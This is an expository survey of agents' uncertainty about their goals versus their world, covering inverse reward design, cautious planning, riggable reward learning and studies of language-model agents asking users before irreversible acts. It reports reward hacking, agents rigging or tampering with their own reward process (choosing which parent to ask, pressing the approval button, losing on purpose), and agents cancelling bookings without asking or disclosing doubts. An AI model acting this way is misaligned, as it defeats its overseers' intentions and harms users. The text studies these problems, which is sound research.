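An agent can use human behaviour as evidence of people's goals if it has a theory of how people act on them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches someone perform a task and infers the reward function behind it. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator chooses an action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, so the demonstrator can make mistakes but makes serious ones less often. Such evidence is often ambiguous because, as Schwarzer and colleagues note, many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it can explain the same behaviour. For example, someone who leaves papers on a desk may want them there or may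 be putting off tidying.

Demonstrations create option value only if more of them will arrive before the agent has to commit. If the agent receives them all before it starts work, they improve its estimate of the mean reward, but it then has no reason to wait.

### Inverse reward design

The reward function a designer writes is also evidence about the designer's goals. Usually the agent takes that function as the definition of its task. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent instead treat it as a proxy reward, meaning an observation about what the designer wants, made with particular situations in mind.

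"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects only grass and dirt, and writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass, but the robot then meets lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her function gives it no sensible value, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight in. A robot that knows where Alice tested her function can reason that adding a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so it has no grounds for thinking that she is indifferent to lava.

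The formal version represents a trajectory by its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and a reward function by a list of weights, one for each feature. Let w be the true weights, w̃ the proxy weights and M the training environment. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts of the behaviour that the proxy produces in M. The observation model is then

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃).

The product w·φ̃ is the true return that the proxy earns in training, so a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour there. The number β represents how good the designer is at writing proxies. The proxy carries no information if β is zero, while a designer with a very large β almost always picks one of the best available proxies.

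Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true weights:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the prior, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every proxy the designer might have written, where φ is the vector of feature counts that proxy would have produced. Dividing by Z(w) measures how well Alice's proxy does compared with the alternatives, so the agent doesn't favour weights that simply give every trajectory a high reward.

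The formula shows why the robot stays unsure about lava. No trajectory in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava count is zero for every possible proxy, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the weights are independent under the prior, reading Alice's function doesn't change the robot's belief about lava.

Z(w) is very hard to compute, because there may be infinitely many proxies and the agent must solve a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations:

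- **Sample-Z** replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample, to which it adds the candidate weights w.
- **MaxEnt-Z** adds up over possible trajectories instead of possible proxies. In effect, the robot works out how it would behave under the proxy in training, pretends that it has watched β demonstrations of that behaviour, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on them.

### The Lavaland experiment

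The experiment uses grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that maximises the proxy with robots that each use one of the two approximations and then plan cautiously. They measured the share of runs in which each robot entered a lava square.

Two of the four conditions give the robot features that identify the terrain directly. In the first, the robot has a lava feature that was always zero in training. The second tests for reward hacking, where an agent earns a high proxy reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The robot has two sensors that always agreed in training, but one registers lava as grass and the other registers it as the target. The robot cannot tell which sensor Alice meant her weights to depend on.

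The other two conditions are more realistic, because no feature indicates lava. The robot sees only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The proxy gives +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, a linear regression on 1,000 examples of these three terrains predicts the reward from the raw numbers. In the other, a classifier labels each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy assigns the reward for that label.

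Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot in the first two conditions, and they avoided it reliably when the features identified the terrain. The results with raw numbers were similar. The classifier made the task much harder for every method. It has to give each lava square one of three wrong labels, so there is a fair chance that it will label at least one of them as the target.

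These results support the claim that a robot can recognise where a proxy stops being informative. They are weaker evidence that the resulting behaviour is good, because the measure counts only contact with lava, and a robot that never left its starting square would score perfectly. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward function. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum of them would match what Alice wants.

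### Planning for the worst case

The robot's uncertainty about lava doesn't keep it out of lava by itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in their appendix that maximising expected reward would be the most straightforward way to plan, but would ignore the uncertainty they had worked to obtain. Such a planner uses only the mean reward. If the robot plans this way and thinks lava is as likely to be good as bad, its mean weight for lava is zero, and it will cross lava whenever that shortens the trip.

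They therefore draw a set of possible weights from the robot's belief and plan for the worst of them. They do this in two ways. One planner gives each whole trajectory ξ its worst total and picks

the ξ that maximises min over w of w·φ(ξ).

The other planner takes the worst weights separately at each step:

the ξ that maximises Σ over t of ( min over w of w·φ(s_t) ).

The step-by-step planner is more pessimistic than the whole-trajectory planner. Suppose the robot must cross one square each of two unfamiliar terrains. Under one set of weights the squares are worth −5 and +5, and under the other +5 and −5. The total is 0 under both, so the whole-trajectory planner scores the route 0. The step-by-step planner takes the worst value for each square and gets −10, although no single reward function in the sample would produce that total.

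Despite this, the step-by-step planner was substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. The suggested reason is the small sample of reward weights. The step-by-step planner can use one sampled set of weights that penalizes lava and another that penalizes a different terrain. The whole-trajectory planner needs a single set that penalizes every dangerous terrain, which the sample may not contain. So part of the extra pessimism makes up for an imperfect calculation of the belief.

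Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to every option's reward makes no difference to an agent that maximises the average. But if the size of the shift depends on the weights, as it does when someone redefines what counts as zero for each feature, a worst-case planner may choose a different action. Suppose action A is worth 5 under one set of weights and 3 under another, and action B is worth 1 and 4 respectively. A's worst case is 3 and B's is 1, so the robot chooses A. If we instead measure rewards relative to B, A is worth +4 or −1 and B is always worth 0, so the robot chooses B.

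Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider three reference points:

- **The starting state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure.
- **The average features from training.** The robot falls back on behaviour like the behaviour the proxy produced there.
- **The other available trajectories.** The robot looks for one that compares well with them under every set of weights.

The second worked best in the preliminary comparison, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Because a designer has to decide which behaviour the robot should treat as safe, the robot's caution depends on more than its uncertainty.

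### Avoiding lava and avoiding gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot also avoids good things it has never seen, such as "a giant pot of gold". Neither gold nor lava appeared in training, so the robot has only its prior belief about each, and the same worst-case rule keeps it away from both.

An agent that acts on option value behaves differently. Suppose a robot's shortest route crosses an unfamiliar patch of ground that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Crossing it also saves 1 compared with going round. The robot can ask its designer about the patch, which lowers its reward by 1.

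| Plan | If the patch is good | If the patch is bad | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross | +11 | −9 | 1 | −9 |
| Ask, then choose | +10 | −1 | 4.5 | −1 |

A robot that maximises the average will ask, then collect the gold or avoid the lava depending on the answer. A robot that plans for the worst case will take the detour without asking. In the worst case the answer is bad news, and the robot takes the same detour having lost 1 by asking, so it won't accept any loss in order to ask. This kind of risk aversion doesn't produce the same behaviour as option value, and can suppress that behaviour. The agent in the previous section that judged actions by a low quantile had the same problem.

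The table also shows why option value can't simply replace risk aversion. If nobody is available to answer, the robot that maximises the average crosses the patch for an expected gain of 1, and half the time it drives into lava. The worst-case robot still goes round. Taking away the chance to learn is therefore a practical way to tell the two apart, because it removes option value but leaves risk aversion in place.

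An agent that plans with the mean reward can still be cautious if it assigns a small probability to a very large loss. If the patch might be worth −1,000 with probability 0.05 and +10 otherwise, its average value is about −40, so the robot goes around it even if it isn't risk-averse. The caution then comes from the designer's prior about how bad unfamiliar things can be. Inverse reward design can't supply that prior, because the proxy reward carries no information about anything missing from training.

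### Giving the robot more to learn

The obvious remedy is to get more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) ask the designer for a separate proxy reward for each of several training environments, then combine the proxies into one belief about the true reward. They assume that each proxy works well in its own environment, so the method isn't meant to reconcile conflicting rewards. In user studies with grid maps and a robot arm, people needed on average 51.4% less time than when they wrote one reward function for all the environments. The shortfall from the best possible return in new environments was also 69.8% smaller. The advantage was greatest when each training environment contained only some of the relevant features.

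The robot still plans with the mean reward, and Ratner and colleagues note that this ignores the remaining uncertainty. All the evidence arrives before the robot starts, so it has a better estimate of the goal but still no option value.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) lets the system choose what to ask. In the paper's example, Alice wants a program to book flights for her. She prefers cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward function on a training list of flights until the program picks the right one, a nonstop daytime flight for $7. She never notices that she left out her dislike of overnight flights, because the program never wrongly chose one. Ordinary inverse reward design can't recover this preference, since it learns from her function only that the $7 flight is best.

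The active version shows Alice two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would choose a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but she prefers the second, so the program learns that she minds overnight flights more than the extra $2. Such comparisons can eventually reveal how the designer ranks all the proxies, whereas a single finished proxy reveals only which one the designer ranks highest.

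The program chooses the question with the largest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the true reward. This favors questions whose answers are hard to predict, but discounts unpredictability that comes only from the designer's mistakes. The designer answers by choosing from a short list of reward functions or by setting a few weights while the others stay fixed.

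Mindermann and colleagues tested this with 20 questions per run, on lists of 100 flights and on a 10 × 10 grid, and measured how far the agent fell short of the best return in 100 new environments. Even randomly chosen small questions did better than full inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Well-chosen questions did better still and often let the system recover the true reward function completely. Answers about simple, linear reward functions were enough for the system to infer a more complicated one. However, a simulated designer gave all the answers, and its errors were exactly the kind that the inference assumed.

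This restores the learning that inverse reward design lacked, but it isn't a full option-value calculation. Asking questions carries no penalty in the experiments, and the agent asks all of them before it acts, so it never has to decide whether an answer is worth a delay. Information gain also measures the reduction in uncertainty rather than the improvement in return, so a question can score well even if none of its answers would change what the agent later does. Lava is still a problem because, as Mindermann and colleagues point out, their method can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, since no question about behaviour there depends on it.

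In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) addresses this with a system that asks questions about the new environments as the robot meets them. Until it has the answers, the robot plans cautiously, either by assuming the worst sampled reward or by penalising squares whose reward it is unsure of. In simulations on 12 × 12 grids, with new features appearing in every batch of environments, the system learned the reward after about 40 belief updates. When it was very uncertain, the variance of the cautious robot's reward was about half that of a robot maximising the average.

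At first, the cautious robot took safe routes that earned much less reward. This loss disappeared abruptly at about the time the system became nearly certain of the true reward. Liampas calls the tendency to ignore good outcomes in favour of certain ones "blindness to success", and found that in some cases the robot stayed near its starting point. The planner uses only the current belief and doesn't anticipate the next answer, so risk aversion is what protects the robot while it is still uncertain. That protection gradually becomes unnecessary as the robot asks more questions.

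### Learning to be cautious

Some agents will have no one to ask. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) study an agent that sees rewards in training but not after deployment, when it meets unfamiliar situations. They define caution as aversion to the risk that comes from the agent's own ignorance rather than from chance events in the world. The designer doesn't tell the agent which states or actions are safe.

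The agent first trains many neural networks on the same experience to predict reward, each with a different random initialization. The networks agree about familiar situations but tend to disagree about new ones, so together they serve as a belief about the reward function. The agent then searches for a policy using a method called k-of-N. It repeatedly draws N reward functions from the belief, picks the k under which its current policy does worst, and shifts the policy towards actions that would have done better on the average of those k. This is the same as planning with the mean reward when k = N, and close to planning for the worst case when k = 1 and N is large.

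In the first task, the agent sees an image of a handwritten digit. It earns 1 for choosing the matching action from ten, or a guaranteed 0.25 for choosing an eleventh action, asking for help. After training, it sees pictures of clothing or letters. An agent using a single network asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. The table shows how often the most cautious version, 1-of-20, asked for help.

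| Images | One policy for the whole set | A separate policy for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits | under 2% | – |
| Clothing | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | 3–6% (range across the k-of-N versions) | 68% |

Caution barely reduced accuracy on familiar digits, where every version scored at least 96.9%. The letters that the agent treated as digits were usually ones that look like digits, such as "o" or "s". The gap between the two columns resembles the difference between the two Lavaland planners. A policy for the whole set is evaluated against the reward functions that are worst on average across all images, whereas a policy for one image is evaluated against the ones that are worst for that image.

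The "ask for help" action gives the agent no information, only a small, certain reward. Choosing it can therefore reflect risk aversion, but not option value. Even a risk-neutral agent would choose it if it knew that it had no idea which digit matched a picture of a boot, because it would expect at most about 0.1 from a guess and 0.25 from asking. The single network's failure is therefore mainly overconfidence, which k-of-N partly corrects.

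A second task separates the two better. Guessing digit a earns a + 1 if right and loses (a + 2)/9 if wrong. A blind guess has an expected value of −0.1 for every digit, so an agent that plans with the mean reward and has no idea what it is looking at would have no reason to prefer any of them. But a wrong 9 loses about 1.22 and a wrong 0 only about 0.22. On pictures of clothing, 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 consistently chose lower digits than the less cautious versions, although nobody had told them that low digits were safer. The effect was smaller for letters.

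The method needs enough training data. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards in the first task and trained on only 1% of the digits, lowering k did not make the agent more cautious, because it hadn't yet learned that the help action was reliable. With 10% of the digits, the effect returned.

In the last task, the agent drives on a two-lane road in a small grid. In training, obstacles appear only beside the road, so the agent never learns what happens if it hits one in its lane. When obstacles later appear on the road, the agents that plan for the average almost always drive at full speed. The cautious agents drive more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds. Some of their networks predict that a collision on the road is as bad as one beside it, and those predictions carry more weight when k is small.

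Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that k-of-N works for tasks like this, which have no fixed end, using policies that depend only on the current state. They assume that the agent is certain of the dynamics and leave the uncertain case to future work. A sound method for that case appears to need policies that depend on the full history, which are far more complex.

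## Whether the two kinds of uncertainty are really different

The distinction between uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about the goal depends partly on how the modeller sets up the problem. A modeller can treat the owner's wishes as another unknown fact about the world, and the usual methods for planning with incomplete information then apply unchanged. On this view, an agent has only one kind of uncertainty and so only one kind of option value.

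### The goal as a hidden part of the world

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent can't see the whole state. After each action it receives an observation whose probability depends on the hidden state, and it updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It then plans over beliefs, much as a Bayes-adaptive agent plans over counts.

Let θ label the reward functions that the agent thinks possible. Turning an unknown reward function into a hidden state takes four steps:

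1. Replace each state s with a pair (s, θ).
2. Let s change as it did before, and let θ never change.
3. Replace the separate reward functions with a single function R(s, θ), which the agent knows.
4. Let the agent see s but not θ, and use its belief about the reward functions as its starting belief about θ.

The agent faces the same problem as before, but it now knows its reward function and is unsure only which state it is in.

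In the bin example, if the robot is unsure what the owner wants, θ is "clutter" with probability 0.8 or "needed" with probability 0.2, and the owner's answer is an observation that depends on θ. If the robot is unsure what the bin does, θ is "holding bin" or "shredder", and the observation comes from the blank sheet. The numbers are the same in both cases, so someone who saw only the probabilities, observations and payoffs couldn't tell which case they came from.

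Economists have a similar device. In *On Supply Side Option Value*, Graham-Tomasi and Myers (1989) point out that tastes that vary with circumstances become constant if we count the same physical good in different circumstances as different goods. An umbrella in the rain and an umbrella in the sun are then two products, and the buyer's taste for each stays the same.

This argument is mathematically correct. Once the modeller has written down the POMDP, the same formula for option value covers both kinds of uncertainty. But the modeller first has to decide what the agent observes, whether θ is fixed, and how to compare rewards under different values of θ. The two kinds of uncertainty differ on all three points.

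### Rewards that the agent never observes

An observation changes the agent's belief about θ only if it is more likely under some values of θ than others. The results of the agent's own movements provide such evidence when θ describes the dynamics, but not when it describes the goal. Evidence about the goal has to come from another source, such as an answer or a reward signal, and the modeller has to specify how that source depends on θ.

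Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* explores what happens when an agent gets no reward signal. One example is a donor in Dominica who pays to prevent malaria in Africa. She cares about the result but may never see it. In the simplest formal case, there are two hypotheses, each with a different right action, and the agent sees the same thing whatever it does. It can never learn which action is right, even if it knows the transition probabilities and no mistake is permanent.

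A modeller can replace the hidden reward with its average under the agent's belief, as in the collapse to the mean described earlier. Kosoy shows that this preserves every policy's expected return but changes its regret, meaning its shortfall from a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. After the replacement, the reference agent knows how the visible world behaves but must average over the reward.

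In the bin example, if no answer is coming, the robot bins the papers and expects a reward of 2. A reference agent that knew the truth would expect 8, so the regret is 6, whether the robot doubts the owner's wishes or the bin. Replacing the reward with its average changes the regret only when the doubt is about the owner. Binning is then worth 2 to the reference agent as well, so the regret drops to 0. When the doubt is about the bin, the robot can see whether the papers survive, so the regret stays at 6. A designer who measured regret with the averaged reward would therefore find no regret in a robot that never learns what its owner wants.

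Kosoy's remedy is to let rewards depend only on differences that some sequence of actions and observations could reveal, at least statistically. Kosoy proves that, under some mathematical conditions, every such reward function has an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. Running the experiment may reduce the reward. In one example, a machine shapes paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter lets the machine see what it has made, but also makes its tools jerk and ruin the work, so it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time.

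In another example, a robot sorts gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It sees every ball and bin but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it can't tell which arrangement earns the reward. This resembles reward uncertainty because the robot is unsure how to score a state it sees completely, but it can settle the doubt by weighing the balls, without asking anyone. Weighing wouldn't help if the robot didn't know whether its owner wanted the balls sorted by weight or by shine. It is therefore more useful to classify a doubt by the evidence that would settle it than by whether it appears in the reward function or the dynamics, because redescribing the states can move it from one to the other.

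Kosoy also proves a bound on regret for agents that have to estimate their reward by experiment. The bound assumes the agent can recover from any mistake, so it doesn't cover the shredder.

### When the agent can influence what it concludes

The second step of the rewriting says that θ never changes. But designers sometimes define an agent's goal as whatever a learning procedure concludes, and the agent's own actions may affect the conclusion. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given the full history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities have the form

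P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The history then matters only as evidence about the environment, and the environment settles the reward function. This is the hidden-state rewriting, stated as a condition that a learning process may or may not meet.

A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable, meaning that no policy changes the average reward function the agent expects to end up with. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both conditions with a child who adopts the career a parent recommends, in a setting where rewards are easier to earn in banking than in medicine.

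- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, and asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The child can't shift the odds, but the career may still depend on whom the child asks.

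An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns its reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to earn the reward if its opponent wins instead. White and Black each still have a 50% chance of being the side whose win earns the reward, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the switch anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

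Armstrong and colleagues prove that a modeller who allows enough possible environments can rewrite any unriggable process as an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history. A riggable process cannot be rewritten this way. The hidden reward functions can be strange. In the rewritten version of the example where the parents answer independently, when both would recommend banking, the true goal is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's, which neither parent meant.

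They tested this on a small grid where money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the career recommended by the first parent it asks, and remains evenly split between the two careers if it asks neither. A second agent, called counterfactual, treats the mother's recommendation as correct, whether or not it asks her. Both agents' scores in the table are based on the mother's recommendation.

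| What the agent believes the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, either one | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

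In the first row, the standard agent wastes time asking a question whose answer it already knows, because only receiving the answer can set its goal. In the second, it avoids asking because an answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. An agent that is learning about a fixed fact never has a reason to refuse free information, because it can ignore what it learns.

The same fault can inflate option value. Suppose the robot with the shredder can ask either the owner or a visitor who calls everything rubbish, and adopts whatever answer it gets. The robot values asking the owner at 6.4 and asking the visitor at 8, because the visitor is certain to approve. But the visitor's answer carries no information, so by the owner's standards asking the visitor is worth 0, the same as waiting and learning nothing. The robot has no such incentive to seek a favorable answer when it is unsure whether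 the bin is harmless, because persuading itself that the bin is harmless wouldn't bring the papers back, and its reward function would still count the loss.

To fix the problem, Armstrong and colleagues make the goal depend on what would have happened under some default policy. They compare three instructions about a reward function written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that was there an hour ago can only read it. An agent told to maximise the one that will be there in an hour can write its own. If the agent is told to maximise the one that would have been there had nobody switched it on, it can still write a note, but it learns nothing about its goal from that note. Designers who want this protection have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, a process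 that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### Reward as value and reward as evidence

These examples rely on two readings of a reward signal. On the constitutive reading, which is the usual one in textbook reinforcement learning, the agent should maximise the signal itself. On the evidential reading, the signal measures something else that matters, as a thermometer measures temperature. On this reading, the textbook case is one in which the signal is always accurate and the agent knows that it is.

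Suppose the owner presses a button when pleased with the robot's work. The owner will probably press it today after seeing a clear desk, and won't miss the papers until next month. If the button press itself is what counts as value, the robot only has to predict whether the owner will press it. It might still delay shredding if it is unsure about that, but this is ordinary uncertainty about the world. Once it is confident that the owner will press the button, it has no reason to wait.

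If the press is evidence, it shows that the owner likes the look of the desk but leaves open whether the papers mattered. The robot might later discover that it destroyed something valuable, so unlike a confident constitutive robot, it has this reason to avoid irreversible acts. As with any doubt about the goal, the reason disappears if the robot can't get further evidence before it shreds the papers.

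The readings also differ over tampering. A robot that presses the button itself has achieved its goal on the constitutive reading. On the evidential reading, it has learned nothing about whether the owner is pleased, because it would have seen the same press either way.

### Uncertain demand and uncertain supply

Economists asked a similar question about goods before they had the irreversibility argument. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, considered goods that people use rarely and unpredictably. According to the summary in Krashinsky (1987), *Option Demand Revisited*, a market may fail to provide such a good if closing it down is irreversible. Krashinsky accepts that the problem is real but objects that an option to buy later is worthless if, as Weisbrod assumes, sellers can charge each customer the most that customer would pay.

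Weisbrod's paper led economists to ask whether people unsure of their future demand for a good would pay more than the expected value of using it to keep it available. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value*, calls the largest sure payment they would make the "option price" and its excess over expected value the "option value". This older concept of option value depends on risk aversion and is different from the net gain from waiting. It can be positive or negative when people are unsure of their own preferences. Bishop (1982), in *Option Value: An Exposition and Extension*, considers people who know what they want but not whether it will be available, and finds that their option value is positive.

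Suppose someone has $100, their satisfaction is the square root of their money, and a park visit is worth another $100 to them whenever they want one.

- **Uncertain demand.** They have a half chance of wanting a visit, and the park stays open only if they pay now. They would pay at most $43.75, which is $6.25 less than the expected value of $50.
- **Uncertain supply.** They certainly want a visit, but without their payment the park has only a half chance of staying open. They would pay up to about $54.29, which is $4.29 more than the expected value.

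Someone who pays for a park they may not want takes on a risk, while someone who pays to secure a park they do want removes one. The premium in the first case could also be positive if the person wants to visit mainly when an extra dollar matters most to them. Uncertain supply doesn't always make the premium positive, either. Graham-Tomasi and Myers report Freeman's objection that the project in Bishop's case removes the risk, and that the sign of the premium is again unclear if the project creates the risk.

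The difference between the two uncertainties in these results depends on how much people value an extra dollar. Graham-Tomasi and Myers prove that if a dollar is worth the same in every circumstance, the option price equals the expected value wherever the uncertainty lies. An agent that maximises expected reward meets this condition, so the contrast between $43.75 and $54.29 doesn't apply to it.

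Economists can't tell whether the demand premium is positive or negative because they have to compare the value of money between different sets of tastes. An agent with several possible reward functions has to make the same kind of comparison. Multiplying one of those functions by ten doesn't change the best policy for that function alone, but it makes the function count ten times as much in the average. An agent unsure only of the dynamics doesn't have this problem, because it scores every possible world with the same reward function.

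### What a preference for flexibility reveals

One might hope to settle the matter by watching what an agent does. If it gives something up to keep its options open, perhaps its choices reveal what it is unsure about. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one of them later, and who never consider a set worse than a smaller set it contains. A diner who already knows what they will want on the night needs only that dish on the menu. If they strictly prefer a menu of fish and pasta to a menu with only fish and also to one with only pasta, they must be unsure what they will want. Kreps showed that, under mild conditions, such a person chooses as if they valued a menu x by

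V(x) = Σ over s of max over b in x of U(b, s),

where b is an option and each s is a possible future taste. The weights on the different tastes are already included in U.

Choices between menus don't uniquely determine the tastes in this formula. Suppose a diner choosing from fish, pasta and soup always prefers a longer menu. On the night, they might want exactly one of the dishes and be indifferent between the other two. Or they might have one of three complete rankings: fish over soup over pasta, pasta over fish over soup, or soup over pasta over fish. Both possibilities lead to the same choice between any two menus.

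Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose a restaurant offers the diner either fish or a coin toss between pasta and soup, then adds a coin toss between fish and pasta. The new option is never useful under the first story, but under the second it is useful on a night when the diner ranks pasta over fish over soup, because it offers a chance of pasta with no risk of soup. Dekel and colleagues prove that if the later tastes obey the rules of expected utility, choices among such menus determine the set of possible tastes. They also show which tastes make the person want more options and which make them want fewer, as when someone would prefer a menu without a tempting dish.

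Such choices don't determine how likely each taste is. The formula uses only the product of a taste's probability and its intensity, so doubling the probability and halving the intensity leaves every choice unchanged. A robot that gives the papers a 0.2 chance of being needed, with a loss of 30, makes the same choices as one that gives them a 0.4 chance with a loss of 15, provided the gain in the other case also rises from 10 to about 13.3. Dekel and colleagues suggest adding something whose value doesn't depend on the unknown taste, such as money, to serve as a common scale. Choices can then reveal the probabilities.

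An agent's choices between menus also don't show whether it is uncertain about its goal or about the world. Dekel and colleagues describe each possible future as a ranking of actions and don't specify what produced the ranking. A robot may come to rank "leave the papers alone" above "bin them" because it learned what the owner wants or because it learned how the bin works. Keeping both actions available is worth the same to the robot in either case, which supports the argument that the two kinds of uncertainty are the same.

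An outside observer can separate the two kinds of uncertainty using events that both the observer and the agent can see. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, writes that earlier models couldn't distinguish tastes from beliefs, and lets the choice among menus depend on such events. In *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), an objective event determines which menu the person gets, an unobserved taste determines how much they enjoy each item, and the model has separate probabilities for the event and the taste. One could do the same with the robot by letting it choose one set of options if the bin turns out to be a shredder and another if it doesn't. If the robot still wants flexibility after learning about the bin, it must be uncertain about something else.

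### Unfamiliar ground

An agent is often uncertain about both its reward and its world model. Suppose a robot can save 4 units by crossing an unfamiliar patch of ground instead of going around it. There is a half chance that its wheels would leave permanent ruts and, independently, a half chance that someone minds ruts. If ruts form and someone minds, that person loses 20 units. The robot can press a wheel into the edge of the patch to see whether ruts form, and it can ask whether anyone minds them. Each check involves a loss of 1 unit.

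| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Cross at once | −1 |
| Go round | 0 |
| Test the ground, then choose | 1 |
| Ask, then choose | 1 |
| Test and ask, then choose | 1 |
| Test, and ask only if ruts form | 1.5 |
| Ask, and test only if someone minds | 1.5 |

Each source of information is worth 1 on its own, but the best plan that uses both is worth only 1.5. Crossing does harm only if ruts form and someone minds them, so if the answer to either question is reassuring, there is no need to ask the other. A designer who calculated an option value for each uncertainty separately and added them would overestimate the total as 2.

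The two kinds of uncertainty are still resolved in different ways. If nobody is available to answer, the robot can test the ground, but it has to go round if ruts form because it can't ask whether they matter. If it can ask but not test, it will find out whether ruts form only when it first crosses, which may be too late.

### Asking and looking in language-model agents

Agents built on language models now face this problem when they delete files or cancel bookings for people. Some of the missing information is in records they can search, and some is known only to the user. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should look something up if a read-only search can settle it, and otherwise ask the user.

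Zhao and colleagues ran 36 earlier agents on 16 tasks in which a user asks the agent to cancel a reservation under a certain name, and two reservations match. No search can show which one the user means, but the agent has to look at the records to discover that the request is ambiguous. The experiment varied what the search returned. When it returned only one matching record, the agents acted in 80% of runs. When it listed both matches, they acted in 20%. When it returned one match and a count of two, they acted in 54%, although the count showed just as clearly that the request was ambiguous. Agents rarely cancelled a reservation in runs where they opened the second record, but they did in about three quarters of the others.

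The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, opened the second record every time the search counted it, and then never acted. When the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that any agent that acts on a single record without asking must fail this way. If its searches look the same with one record and with two, it will act equally often in both cases before it asks a question. Kosoy's example has the same obstacle, since nothing the agent sees there depends on the fact it needs.

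In a second set of tasks, the user's wish is clear but a factual claim may be false, as when the user says a folder is empty but the record shows one item. The 27 agents that acted reliably when the claim was true went ahead 28% of the time when it was false, compared with 67% when the user made no claim. Agents also opened the contents about three times as often when the user had made the claim. These agents seem to check a statement about the world more readily than their own understanding of the request, although Zhao and colleagues caution that the two sets of tasks differ in several ways.

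Zhao and colleagues also made the act reversible for 13 of the earlier agents. The agents that had previously held back acted more often, as they should under option-value reasoning. However, being able to undo an act helps only if the user knows there is something to undo, and 11 of the 12 agents that acted on a counted second match told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

Other studies suggest that recognising a gap and asking about it are separate skills. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models can identify ambiguous questions when asked to, but rarely ask for clarification when they are just given the question. Giving them retrieved documents made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. Asking less is a mistake if the documents describe the world but the ambiguity is about what the user wants. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites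 earlier work in which agents tended to invent missing details of a request instead of asking for them.

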